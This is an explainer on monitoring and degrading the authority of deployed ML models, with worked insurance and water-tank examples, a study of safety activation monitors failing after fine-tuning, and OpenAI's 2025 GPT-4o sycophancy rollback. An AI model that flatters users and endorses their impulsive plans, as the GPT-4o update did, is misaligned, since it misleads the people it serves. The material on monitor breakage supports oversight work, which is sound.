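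*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes two other approaches. Amoukou and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate the first model's errors and monitor those estimates. The second model can also go stale. Prinster and colleagues (2025) use a test that adapts to mild changes in the inputs and classifies harmful changes as either a changed relation between inputs and answers or an extreme change in the inputs.

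A compromise is to combine many synthetic labels with a few true ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to produce the synthetic labels. From both sets of labels, they calculate an anytime-valid lower bound on the running error and compare it with an upper bound on the error under normal conditions. Their limit on false alarms holds without assumptions about the data, but they don't guarantee that the monitor will catch every harmful change. The insurer could use its 50 audited decisions a day as the true labels.

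Methods that use only inputs still miss the change Solozobov found, where the relation between inputs and answers changes but the inputs do not. Label-free alarms are most useful as a reason to audit more cases quickly, but their absence should not be a reason to audit fewer.

### Four explanations, in order

When an alarm goes off, the insurer should consider at least four explanations. The monitor may be broken, the data feed may be corrupt, a new release of the model may be faulty, or the world may have changed. It makes sense to run the quick, easy checks first. Sadeghian and colleagues separate calculations that can run on the newest inputs from those that must wait for correct answers, and the insurer's checks can be divided the same way.

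| Possible cause | Checks that work at once | Checks that need correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Broken monitor | Recalculate the score from the raw audit records; confirm that the sample was random and came from the right model version | Give auditors old cases whose answers are settled |
| 2. Corrupt feed | Look for missing values, failed joins, old data and changed units; compare totals with an independent source | Confirm that the error rate falls after the repair |
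| 3. Faulty release | Compare the start of the trouble with the release log; run stored inputs through the model and compare the outputs with saved ones | Compare the error rates of the old and new versions on the same audited cases |
| 4. Changed world | Look for a change in the mix of cases | Compare error rates before and after the change among cases with similar inputs |

A change in the world is the last explanation to check, because its most important form, a new relation between inputs and answers, has no quick test. Engineers mostly identify it by ruling out the other explanations. A single clean result rules out very little, though. At Cloudflare, the fault came and went every few minutes, so a check at the wrong moment would have found nothing. Finding one fault also doesn't rule out another, since a feed can break in the same week that fraudsters change their methods.

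The insurer can suspend the most dangerous actions before it starts on these checks.

### Monitors that go stale

Updating a model can break its monitor without any visible fault, yet operators tend to trust a monitor because it has worked before. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested whether updates break activation monitors, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal values, or activations, to flag conditions such as a harmful request. Duan trained monitors for four tasks on two openly available language models, froze the monitors, and retested them after updating the models in up to twelve ways. There were 2,520 tests in total, across different layers and training samples.

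The measure was AUC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 tests, and no monitor dropped below 0.70, the level at which Duan counted it as unusable. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, lowered AUC by that much in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method, and 13.75% of tests ended with an unusable monitor.

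The damage also varied by task. Monitors for personal information had the larger fall in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for monitors that separate unsafe requests from similar safe ones. Part of the difference may be because two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the models to handle personal information differently.

In most cases the updated model still contained the information that the monitor needed, but in a different form. When Duan trained new monitors on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired the original monitors without retraining them, by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, calculating a mapping from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the original monitor to the mapped values. In a separate set of 216 tests, this method repaired all 111 monitors that needed it. A repair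 counted if it recovered half the lost AUC or brought AUC above 0.70, which is a fairly low standard, but the monitors for personal information returned almost exactly to their original level. The study covers only two models, with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones.

The insurer's residual monitor also depends on the model version, even though it doesn't read activations. Its reference value is set for a healthy model that errs on 4% of decisions. A new version that also takes on harder claims might err on 6% when working as intended. The audit would then find three errors on a normal day, and false alarms would come far more often than once every 244 days. Anyone who changes the model, including by rollback, has to check the monitor's settings before relying on its next alarm.

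### A corrupt feed or a changed population

A fault in the data and a real change among customers can look identical in the inputs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how much each has listened recently. If people lose interest, recorded listening falls and more of them leave. Recorded listening also falls if the software fails to match some users with their listening records and fills in zeros, although those users are as loyal as before.

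The two causes need different repairs, and confusing them makes any estimate of the model's performance unreliable. Leest and colleagues simulated a change in behaviour, a failed match affecting half the users, and both together. They then estimated the model's current F1 score without using the correct answers for the new data. One method assumed that the population had changed, and another that only the recording had changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate, where "no change" means assuming that the old score still applied.

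| What really changed | Assuming no change | Assuming a changed population | Assuming changed recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption was right, but worse than doing nothing when the assumption was wrong or only partly right. An insurer that skips the diagnosis and uses a sophisticated method may therefore make its estimate less accurate.

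Most faults in a feed leave traces in its logs. Leest and colleagues list six common kinds:

- a field that is missing more often than before
- a failed join, which loses every field from one table
- a stored summary that has not refreshed on schedule
- a stream of events that is running behind
- a changed lookup, so that the same code now produces a different category
- a partial software update, so that two versions calculate the same input differently

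Engineers can check all six at once by comparing records such as data age and version numbers with those from a healthy period. But the size of a fault is a poor predictor of how much harm it does. Losing a whole group of columns may barely affect a model that hardly uses them, while a short delay in one important input may do serious damage.

Leest and colleagues measure the harm by reproducing the fault on older cases whose answers are known. Suppose the insurer finds that 30% of claims are arriving without photographs. It can delete the photographs from a random 30% of last year's settled claims, run the model on them and count the errors. If the error rate rises from 4% to about 10%, the missing photographs are enough to explain the alarm. If it rises only to 5%, something else is wrong as well. The test also shows how much a repair would reduce errors, which helps engineers decide which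 fault to fix first.

The full method also adjusts the old cases to match today's mix of customers. In the paper's experiments, treating the two sources of change separately generally improved the estimates. The main experiments assume that engineers have already found the fault. The method also assumes that cases that look alike in the unaffected inputs still have the same chance of each answer. A new kind of fraud would break that assumption, so the method cannot replace the audit.

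### A mass balance for the water tank

Physical systems offer a check that most claims systems lack, because the laws of physics do not drift. The water entering a tank minus the water leaving it must equal the change in volume. Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues (2026), in *BALLAST*, built this rule into a monitor for a simulated water-treatment plant. The plant also has a learned model, a "digital twin", that forecasts tank levels and other readings. The residual is

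r = |change in volume per hour − inflow + outflow|

The calculation takes the change in volume from the level sensor, and the inflow and outflow from the commands sent to the valve and pump. At normal settings, 2.5 cubic metres enter and 1.8 leave each hour, so the volume should rise by 0.7 cubic metres an hour. If the sensor shows a constant level, the residual is 0.7, above the alarm limit of 0.35.

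The residual is most useful alongside a second comparison, between the learned model's forecasts and the sensor readings. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues state rules for two of the combinations:

| | Mass balance holds | Mass balance fails |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts match the sensors | No sign of a fault | Sensor data are corrupt, and the model has learned to follow them |
| Forecasts differ from the sensors | The learned model is wrong | No rule; possible causes include a leak or a failing pump |

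How quickly a learned model's forecasts go wrong helps to show the cause. Tampering with the model produces a sudden gap between forecasts and readings, while wear on the equipment produces one over weeks. The monitor therefore reports an attack only if the gap passes its limit within an hour of operation, and treats slower changes as maintenance problems. Speed would be a less useful guide in insurance, where a fraud ring can start overnight.

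The mass balance also has weaknesses. An attacker who falsifies both the sensor readings and the command records can make them balance. The rule also assumes that the pump moves as much water as it did when new. If wear reduced the pump's flow by 10%, the residual would be 0.18, well below the limit. The alarm would go off only if the flow fell by more than 19%, and engineers might then mistake a worn pump for a corrupt sensor.

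Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues tested what happens when the learned model goes stale. A safety filter uses the model to forecast the water process, and blocks changes to the plant's computer network if the forecast shows the process leaving its safe range. The researchers created a mismatch by altering the model's description of the pump and valve while keeping the simulated plant the same. In 50 half-hour runs without this mismatch, the process never left its safe range. With a 10% error in pump efficiency, the average squared deviation from target rose by 85% and the process left its safe range once. With several errors combined, it left five times. The researchers judge that the model needs retraining once the mismatch exceeds about 15%.

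These counts are small. Even zero violations in 50 runs leaves a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the chance of a violation per run. The test also did not examine the residual monitor, because the monitor's calculation does not use the learned model that was altered. Testing it would require wearing out the simulated pump itself, which, according to the paper, has not been done. The paper's estimate that refreshing the model would take two to four days has not been checked by measurement either.

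The insurer can use its accounts for a rough equivalent. The payments recorded in the claims system should equal the money that leaves the bank, and the number of claims the system receives should equal the number that customers submitted. If either total doesn't match, the feed is suspect. The insurer can detect a mismatch the same day, without knowing which claims were valid.

### Faulty releases and a changed world

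A faulty release is usually the easiest cause to confirm. Engineers keep a fixed set of past inputs and the outputs that the approved model gave for them, then run the same inputs through the model now in service. If the outputs differ, someone has changed the model or the code around it. Because the test uses stored inputs, a corrupt live feed cannot affect the result. After an intentional release, different outputs are expected, and engineers need audited cases to tell which version is better.

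If the monitor, the feed and the release all pass their checks, the world has probably changed, and the next step is to find out which claims are affected. Suppose coastal claims make up a tenth of the model's decisions. If errors had risen evenly across all claims, about one in ten errors would be coastal. But if coastal claims account for the whole rise in the error rate from 4% to 10%, the model now gets about 64% of them wrong. About 3.2 of the five errors the audit finds each day would then be coastal, compared with 0.2 a day before the rise. A few days of audits would make this obvious, and the insurer could stop using the model for coastal claims while still using it for the rest.

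## Setting levels of authority and the triggers between them

The insurer could reduce the model's authority only partly, by withdrawing it from coastal claims, capping the sums it may pay, or letting it recommend while people decide. These choices are hard to make well just after an alarm, when nobody knows the cause and claims keep arriving, so the insurer should write them down beforehand as authority levels. For each level, it needs to settle what the model may still do, what triggers the move to it, whom to tell and how long the model may stay there.

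### Six levels for the claims system

Suppose the model may normally settle claims of up to €20,000, and 100 of its 1,000 daily claims are for more than €5,000. In the table, "score" means the running CUSUM score from the daily audits. At every level below full authority, a person must approve any policy cancellation.

| Level | What the system may still do | Trigger | Whom to tell | Longest stay |
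|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full authority | Model settles claims up to €20,000 and cancels policies | None (normal operation) | Nobody | 3 days, renewed by each valid audit report |
| Lower money limit | Model settles claims up to €5,000; reviewers take larger ones | Score passes 4 | Engineers, head of reviewers | 14 days |
| Fewer kinds of claim | Model settles every kind except the affected one | Score passes 6 and audits tie the errors to one kind | The same people, claims manager | 14 days |
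| Recommendations only | Model suggests an answer; a reviewer decides | Investigators confirm an organised fraud that the model missed | Claims manager, reviewers | 1 day |
| Fixed rule | Rule decides; model runs in shadow | Score passes 8 | Claims manager, customer service | 14 days |
| Stop | Nothing; reviewers decide the most urgent claims | Claim counts or payments do not reconcile | Senior management, waiting customers | 1 day |

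Each of the three score thresholds sets how much evidence is required for one reduction in authority. The next table assumes, as before, that the model goes stale once every two years and that false alarms are as frequent as the guarantee allows. The delays exclude the extra day the audit team takes to report.

| Score | Average days between false alarms, at least | Probability that the model is stale | Average delay if it is stale |
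|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39 | 5% | 2.3 days |
| 6 | 244 | 25% | 3.5 days |
| 8 | 1,526 | 68% | 4.6 days |

Suspending automatic cancellations breaks even at 5%, so a score of 4 is just enough to justify it. The money limit can share this trigger because a false alarm does little harm when reviewers already have room for 100 more claims a day. The fixed rule breaks even at 50%, so it should take effect only at a score of 8. Waiting for 8 instead of 6 costs about €14,000 each time the model is stale, while a false alarm that leaves the rule in place for 14 days costs €168,000.

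The "recommendations only" and "stop" levels can last only a day because reviewers can decide just 200 of the 1,100 claims that arrive each day. Each day at either level leaves 900 claims waiting. If reviewers had to clear that backlog themselves after normal work resumed, with room for 100 extra claims a day, they would need nine days.

When a level's time runs out, the claims manager has to choose again. The system should not regain authority automatically, because if the refresh is late, a stale model would regain its authority on day 15. Nor should a stop extend automatically, because another 900 people would then wait without anyone having decided that they should.

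### Why the levels do not form a single line

The money limit and the exclusion of coastal claims cannot be ranked as higher and lower levels of authority. Under the money limit, the model may settle a €3,000 coastal claim but not a €12,000 inland claim. If coastal claims are excluded instead, it may settle the inland claim but not the coastal one. The insurer could apply both restrictions at once, but each would send 100 claims a day to reviewers, who can take only 100 more. If large claims are equally common everywhere, ten claims would fall under both restrictions and reviewers would receive 190 extra, so the fixed rule would have to decide some of them.

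Different faults also call for different reductions. *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* describes an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. In murky water, the vehicle is allowed 15 seconds instead of 5 to regain sight of the pipe. If a thruster fails, the required thrust falls from 100 newtons to 50. Murky water is no reason to accept less thrust, so the two requirements weaken and recover separately. The insurer likewise needs to be able to move its system straight from full authority to a stop if its claim counts do not match.

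An early and widely used scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked automation on ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts without human input. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is more flexible. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. "Recommendations only" keeps the model's analysis and returns the choice to a person, while the fixed rule discards the model's analysis but leaves the choice and the payment automatic. Because they automate different stages, the two can't usefully be ranked by how automated they are.

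Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging a design first by its effect on people, including their workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skills, and second by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its actions. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) traces the related idea of adaptive automation, in which the division of work changes during operation. Some of that research uses measurements of the operator's state to decide when to change the division, whereas the insurer's triggers depend on the model's errors.

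The evidence behind these theories is disputed. David Kaber, who has worked on them, argued that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of his criticism and with his call to study real operating environments instead of constrained artificial ones. The four stages are a good checklist of what an insurer could automate or hand back, but a poor basis for predicting how well its reviewers will perform at each level.

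### Smaller actions, fewer cases, reversible actions and approval

Limiting the size of each action is useful when one decision can do great damage. It can also make a large fraud easier to find. A gang that wants €3.6 million needs at least 180 payments at a limit of €20,000, and 720 at a limit of €5,000. The audit samples 5% of the model's decisions, so on average it would examine 9 of the 180 payments or 36 of the 720. But a patient gang can still collect the full amount unless the insurer also caps the total that one garage or bank account can receive.

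Limiting the controller to small actions can be dangerous in the water tank. Suppose demand suddenly rises by 1 cubic metre an hour, but a restricted controller is allowed to raise the inflow by only 0.2 cubic metres an hour at the start of each hour. The shortfall is 0.8 cubic metres in the first hour, then 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so the tank loses 2 cubic metres before inflow catches up. This loss is harmless in a full tank but could drain one that is nearly empty.

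Reducing the number of cases the model decides works best when its errors are concentrated in one group. If coastal claims account for the whole rise in errors, the stale model gets 64 of its 100 coastal claims wrong each day and 36 of the other 900. If the fixed rule takes over the coastal claims and errs on 7% of them, as it does elsewhere, the system makes 43 wrong decisions a day, costing €17,200, compared with €28,000 if the rule handled everything. If errors had instead risen evenly across all claims, withdrawing a tenth of them from the model would barely reduce the total.

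Limiting a system to reversible actions works only if somebody finds the mistakes in time to reverse them. A cancellation with 30 days' notice gives little protection if it takes six months to learn whether the decision was correct. The audit would catch about one wrong cancellation in twenty before it took effect. Money paid to a fraudster may be impossible to recover, although the accounting system allows a reversal. This limit suits mistakes that the affected person will notice and report quickly, such as a repair authorised for the wrong car.

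Requiring approval before execution suits rare, serious actions where a reviewer can get information the model lacks. Cancelling a policy usually qualifies, because the reviewer can phone the customer first. Approval helps much less with convincingly forged invoices, because the reviewer works from the same invoice as the model. Approval is also the most expensive limit per case.

### Immediate and persistent breaches

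Some signals justify action after a single reading. If customers submitted 1,100 claims and the system received 700, something is probably broken, and waiting for a second mismatch would allow more bad decisions. Audit counts need more than one reading, because even a model that works well makes more errors on some days. CUSUM already tests for persistence, so its score needs no extra waiting period.

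Simpler persistence rules often require several consecutive bad readings, which is risky when a fault comes and goes. In the Cloudflare outage, good files came between the bad ones at first, and later every file was bad. A rule that required ten bad minutes in a row could therefore have raised the alarm later than one that counted bad readings over the past hour.

Requiring bad readings to persist before a trigger fires also delays the response, and in a physical system harm may occur during the delay. If the tank holds two hours of water, a trigger that waits for three bad hourly readings fires too late. The wait and the response together must be shorter than the time harm takes to occur, so the tank also needs an immediate trigger based on the water level itself.

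Without hysteresis, chance can quickly undo a reduction in authority. Suppose the score reaches 8.1 and the fixed rule takes over. If the model could return as soon as the score fell below 8, a single day with three or fewer audited errors would bring it back, and a stale model has such a day about one time in four. With hysteresis, the insurer might restore authority only once the score has returned to zero and engineers have found the cause.

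Restricting a model changes the evidence about it, and hysteresis alone does not solve this problem. After the insurer withdraws coastal claims, the model's error rate on its remaining work falls to 4%. The score drifts back to zero in five or six days, so the model appears to have recovered. If coastal claims then return to the model, errors rise and the alarm goes off again, in a cycle of about a week and a half. To prevent this, the model should keep producing shadow decisions on the withdrawn claims, and the auditors should sample those decisions too.

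### Authority that expires

Every trigger based on an alarm depends on a working monitor. If the audit reports stop arriving, no alarm goes off. A badly written program can also treat a missing report as a day with zero errors. It then subtracts 3.27 from the score for each missing report, so a stale model with a score of 5.2 is back at zero in two days.

The remedy is to make authority expire unless fresh evidence renews it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) proposes this for data centres and the networks that connect them. Before a control program can move work between sites or change a cooling setting, a digital twin (a simulation of the equipment) has to check the action and issue a certificate, which lapses if conditions change before the action takes place. Each sensor reading also carries a flag marking it as a fresh measurement, an estimate or a cautious substitute. If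 a critical reading is too old, the control program stops optimising.

For the insurer, full authority could last three days, with each valid audit report starting a new three-day period. If no valid report arrives in that time, the system drops to the lower money limit, and after three more days without one, to the fixed rule. Three days is long enough to cover a weekend when the auditors don't work. Each extra day would let an unmonitored stale model cost €12,000 more than the fixed rule.

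A broken audit may report zero errors every day, so the insurer must not renew the model's authority just because a report arrives on time. A healthy model has no errors on about one day in seven, but five such days in a row should happen only about once in 22,000 five-day periods. The insurer can test the audit by planting a few old claims with known wrong decisions. It renews authority only if the report covers all 50 decisions, comes from the right model version and identifies most of the planted errors.

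Even then, a renewed permission shows only that the monitor works and has found no strong evidence of staleness. When the tank controller's permission expires, another controller must also take over the valve, such as one that responds only to the water level.

### Drift2Act and its gate

Drift2Act, the controller Lamaakal and colleagues present in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, lets a model act only while audited cases show that its error rate is below a limit. Ordinary alarms, by contrast, leave a model in charge until there is evidence against it.

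The controller first estimates what kind of drift is under way. It compares the latest 256 inputs with 2,048 from a clean period after launch, and measures how far the model's internal representation of them has moved, how much its confidence has changed and whether a small classifier can tell old inputs from new. It also looks for shifts within subgroups and, once answers arrive, for worse calibration. It then updates its belief in four possibilities: no drift, covariate drift, concept drift and subgroup drift, which affects only a minority of cases. The update multiplies two numbers for each type and rescales the results to add up to 1:

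new belief ∝ chance of the evidence under that type × belief carried over from the previous step

Suppose the carried-over belief is 0.85 for no drift and 0.05 each for covariate drift, concept drift and subgroup drift. New evidence is ten times as likely under covariate drift as under no drift, twice as likely under concept drift and four times as likely under subgroup drift. Multiplying each belief by its relative likelihood gives 0.85, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.20. After rescaling these to sum to 1, the belief in no drift is 52% and the belief in covariate drift is 30%.

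A table of expected gains turns these beliefs into a choice of action. Lamaakal and colleagues calculated the gains from 200 artificial drift episodes for each dataset, where one unit means a fall of 10 percentage points in the error rate after 150 steps. Adapting the model to unlabelled inputs gains 0.70 under covariate drift but only 0.30 under concept drift, where requesting correct answers gains 0.75. The controller weighs these gains against the cost of each action:

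| Action | Cost in units |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Request correct answers | 0.05 each |
| Recalibrate | 0.2 |
| Abstain or hand over | 0.3 |
| Adapt to recent inputs | 1.0 |
| Roll back | 1.5 |
| Retrain | 12.0 |

None of the four types covers a corrupt data feed. The controller would probably classify one as covariate drift, for which its most common low-resource response is to adapt the model, in this case to the bad inputs.

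The gate works separately from the belief. It takes a random sample of n recent cases, finds the share that the model got wrong, and adds an anytime-valid margin:

upper bound = observed error rate + √(ln(π²n² ÷ 6δₜ) ÷ 2n)

Here δₜ is the chance of error allowed at step t, and these chances add up to 5% over all steps. If the bound is at most 20%, the controller may do nothing, recalibrate, adapt or request answers. If the bound is higher, the system must abstain or hand cases over, and the controller schedules a rollback, or retraining if a rollback is unavailable. The controller must wait 400 steps between rollbacks and 800 between retrainings.

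Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals in which a model looks for tumours. The images arrived hospital by hospital, and correct answers came 50 steps late. They counted a step as a violation if the error rate exceeded 20%.

| Policy | Total cost | Violations | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Abstain when the model is unsure | 9.8 | 14 | 160 |
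| Drift2Act without the gate | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Adapt at every step | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |

The pattern was similar on other data streams. Drift2Act had one violation on a stream of pictures in changing styles, where alarms alone had 63, and none on an artificial image stream or a stream of Amazon reviews. These results depended on a supply of answers. On Camelyon17, cutting the budget from 3,000 answers to 1,000 produced two violations and lengthened recovery to 86 steps.

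### What the zero leaves out

When the system can abstain, Lamaakal and colleagues count errors only among the cases it decides. A claims system could therefore record no violations by deciding ten easy claims correctly and passing the other 990 to reviewers with room for 100, leaving 890 people waiting. The paper's formal safety requirement includes a minimum share of cases that the system must decide itself, but the researchers do not report that share in their results. The comparison with alarms alone is uneven because that policy never abstains, so all its errors count. The policy that abstains when unsure is a fairer comparison, and it had 14 violations.

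The bound also covers only past cases, in a window of 1,024 whose newest case is 50 steps old. Suppose the error rate jumps from 5% to 35%. For 50 steps the window contains no cases from after the change, and its average error passes 20% only after another 512 steps. The added margin closes the gate sooner, but the guarantee still applies to the average over the window, so the current error rate could still be above 20%.

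The controller requests at most 64 answers a step, which is too few to open the gate on their own. Even with no errors, the margin alone would be 31% with 64 answers, and it would take about 180 answers to open the gate at the first step and about 370 by step 1,000. A gate that stayed shut would explain the lack of violations, but it would not fit the paper's finding that Drift2Act intervened unnecessarily on only about 10% of steps. The controller presumably reuses answers from earlier steps, though the paper does not say how many.

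The total costs don't follow from the unit costs either. Adapting costs one unit, yet the policy that adapted at every step had a total cost of only 58, even though its recovery alone took 74 steps. The policy that only raised alarms had a total cost of 3.2, even though it took no action. The totals may rank the policies correctly, but an operator should not use them to plan a budget.

A gate of this kind suits operators who can check many cases quickly. With 50 audits a day, the insurer would need 73 days to show that a healthy model errs on less than 8% of claims. Using the fixed rule until then would cost €876,000. Gating only cancellations would cost €43,800 over the same period, because withholding them costs €600 a day. However, the auditors would have to sample proposed cancellations separately, because a low error rate on ordinary claims is weak evidence of a low error rate on cancellations.

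### Two designs without tests

*Assured autonomy* and Cruzes's *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* both propose rules for reducing authority, but neither tests them. The first describes itself as conceptual, and the second is a tutorial survey.

*Assured autonomy* ties each signal to a trigger, an action and a named person responsible for escalation. Signals include near misses, growing queues and repeatedly reaching a safety limit. If a signal breaches a hard threshold, the system is restricted to a narrower set of actions. If breaches persist, it changes to a conservative policy, and if the risk stays high, a person must authorise each commitment. Designers should set the thresholds by weighing missed problems, false alarms, delay and reviewers' workload, and should log the reason for every change.

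Making human authorisation the last step makes sense for a warehouse that places a few large orders a day. For the insurer, it would leave 900 claims a day unanswered in a long crisis, so the fixed rule has to stay in force for most of that period. The scheme leaves the thresholds to each operator, and nobody has measured how often its three steps would trigger or whether they would prevent losses.

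Cruzes deals with the loss of the digital twin that normally checks each action. Operators list in advance the actions that are safe enough to take without it. In a data centre, these are actions that do not increase power use, move computing work or change network routes. All other actions wait until the twin returns. If the control programs for power, cooling and computing lose contact with their coordinator, each one keeps the last settings the coordinator approved for all of them together.

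A list like this is easy to check and does not depend on any model being right, but it forbids some actions that an emergency may require. If a cooling unit fails while the twin is down, for example, the list prohibits moving work away from the overheating site. Cruzes recommends reviewing the list periodically, and an operator could add emergency actions with their own conditions. The insurer's list might allow the system to acknowledge claims and ask for missing documents. A list that only forbids changes would not suit the tank, because leaving the valve alone is also an action.

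## Rolling back to an earlier version

A rollback replaces the insurer's current model with an earlier version that has the same authority, whereas the six authority levels restrict the model or hand its work to something else. This fixes a fault introduced by an update, such as a training set full of mislabelled claims. If the world has changed, however, the earlier version may be staler than the current one, because it learned from older cases. If the current model misses a new kind of invoice fraud, a version trained a year earlier is unlikely to catch it.

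Rolling back a model restores the old version but not the conditions in which it worked. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* that how well a learned robot skill works depends on its surroundings, which may have changed since training. By contrast, rollback works well for ordinary software because a program that sorted names correctly last year will still sort them correctly today.

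### The break-even for a rollback

Suppose the current model errs on 10% of decisions. If its latest release is at fault, the earlier version would err on 5%. If the world has changed, the earlier version would err on 12%. Let q be the probability that the release is at fault. The average error rate after a rollback is then

5% × q + 12% × (1 − q) = 12% − 7% × q

The rollback's error rate is below the current model's 10% when q is greater than 2/7 (about 0.29). The fixed rule's error rate is 7% whatever the cause, so the rollback does better than the fixed rule only when q is greater than 5/7 (about 0.71).

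| Probability of a release fault | Daily cost of keeping the model | Daily cost of rolling back | Daily cost of the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | €40,000 | €42,400 | €28,000 |
| 0.5 | €40,000 | €34,000 | €28,000 |
| 0.8 | €40,000 | €25,600 | €28,000 |

Between 0.29 and 0.71, rolling back is better than doing nothing but worse than using the rule. An insurer that compares the earlier version only with the current one will therefore roll back too often.

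These figures apply only if the alarm is genuine. If the current model is healthy, a rollback raises the error rate only from 4% to 5% and costs €4,000 a day, compared with €12,000 for the rule. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 50% chance the model is healthy, a 40% chance of a release fault and a 10% chance that the world has changed. Keeping the model and using the rule both give an expected error rate of 7%, while rolling back gives 5.7%. A rollback can therefore make sense soon after a release, before the evidence is strong enough to justify switching to the rule.

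The insurer can estimate q from the timing of the trouble. Suppose one genuine alarm in four has come from a release in the past, and the insurer releases a new version every 30 days. The audit score dates the start of the trouble only roughly, so 80% of release faults appear to begin within three days of a release. A change in the world would appear to begin in those three days by chance 10% of the time. If the trouble does seem to begin then, the odds of a release fault rise from 1:3 to

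(1 ÷ 3) × (0.8 ÷ 0.1) = 8:3

This makes q about 0.73, just enough to justify a rollback over the rule. If the trouble begins at any other time, q falls to about 0.07.

The 10% is probably too low, because insurers often release new versions when conditions are changing. If they retrained the model because fraud was rising, the release and the change in fraud will happen close together. With 20%, q is only 0.57 and the rule is the better choice.

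### A release fault at OpenAI

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, was a clear case of a release fault, and OpenAI withdrew it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on 25 April 2025, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's early explanation was that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

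Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. The next day it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Nothing important about ChatGPT's users had changed in those few days, so the previous version was unlikely to have gone stale.

Before OpenAI released the update, automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. A trial that measures user approval is badly suited to finding flattery, however many users take part.

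### Carrying out a rollback

The insurer should first look for the newest version released before the trouble began, which may not be the one just before the current model. If the errors began with version 8 and version 9 has since replaced it, returning to version 8 will probably bring them back. Engineers should also check why they retired the version they choose, in case fraudsters had learned to exploit a weakness in it.

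The earlier version also has to be usable. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking this before installing an upgrade, since the upgrade can make rollback impossible. In the paper's example, a robot's new grasping skill succeeds more often than the old one but omits an alignment check that the rollback procedure relied on.

Next, engineers restore the settings and programs that belong with the chosen version and test the result on recent cases. The auditors have already found the correct answers for 50 claims a day, so engineers can run the earlier version on those claims at once. Claims that both versions get right, or both get wrong, do not help to choose between them. McNemar's test uses only the claims on which exactly one version is right:

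z = (a − b) ÷ √(a + b)

Here a is the number of claims that only the earlier version gets right, and b is the number that only the current version gets right. Suppose the insurer has 150 audited claims from the three days since the trouble began, with a = 11 and b = 3. Then z is 8 ÷ √14, or about 2.1. If the two versions were equally good, a result this favourable to the earlier version would occur only about 3% of the time. If instead a = 4 and b = 7, z is −0.9 and the insurer has no reason to roll back. The insurer can also run the fixed rule on the same claims to compare it with both versions.

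Switching in stages limits the damage if the restored version is also faulty, but it delays the benefit. If the current model errs on 10% of decisions and the earlier one on 5%, leaving 800 of the 1,000 daily claims with the current model leads to 40 extra errors a day, which cost €16,000. The audited claims have already provided evidence of accuracy, so the trial mainly needs to show that the restored system runs properly, which may take only an hour or two.

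One warning sign is a restored version that gives every claim the same answer while the current model's answers vary. Sadeghian and colleagues use this sign when correct answers arrive late. They advise against stopping a trial only because two models disagree, since a good replacement should disagree with a bad model.

The water tank has one valve, so two controllers cannot share the work in this way. Operators can run the earlier controller in shadow and switch when the tank is about half full, which leaves room for error in both directions. The restored controller must start from the current water level and valve setting. If engineers also restore a saved copy of its memory, it may act on a water level from months ago. Similarly, the insurer should keep its list of known fraudulent garages up to date when it rolls back the model.

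After rolling back, the insurer should keep the restored version in place and suspend automatic retraining and releases. Otherwise the next scheduled release may reintroduce the fault. Engineers can run the rejected version in shadow mode, where its outputs don't affect decisions, while they look for the cause.

The insurer also needs a way to end the hold if the rollback was a mistake. If the world has changed, the restored version gets 12% of decisions wrong and costs €20,000 a day more than the fixed rule. An audit score set for this version would detect the problem in about three days, and reporting would take another day, so a mistaken rollback costs about €80,000 before the rule takes over. A correct rollback saves €8,000 a day compared with the rule, or €112,000 over a 14-day refresh. The break-even value of q therefore falls from 0.71 to 80 ÷ (80 + 112), or about 0.42. This means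 an insurer that can quickly reverse a rollback can try one on weaker evidence.

### What breaks when only the weights go back

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Restoring an earlier version's weights is easy, since they usually sit in one file, but that version also depends on programs and settings that may have changed since it was last used.

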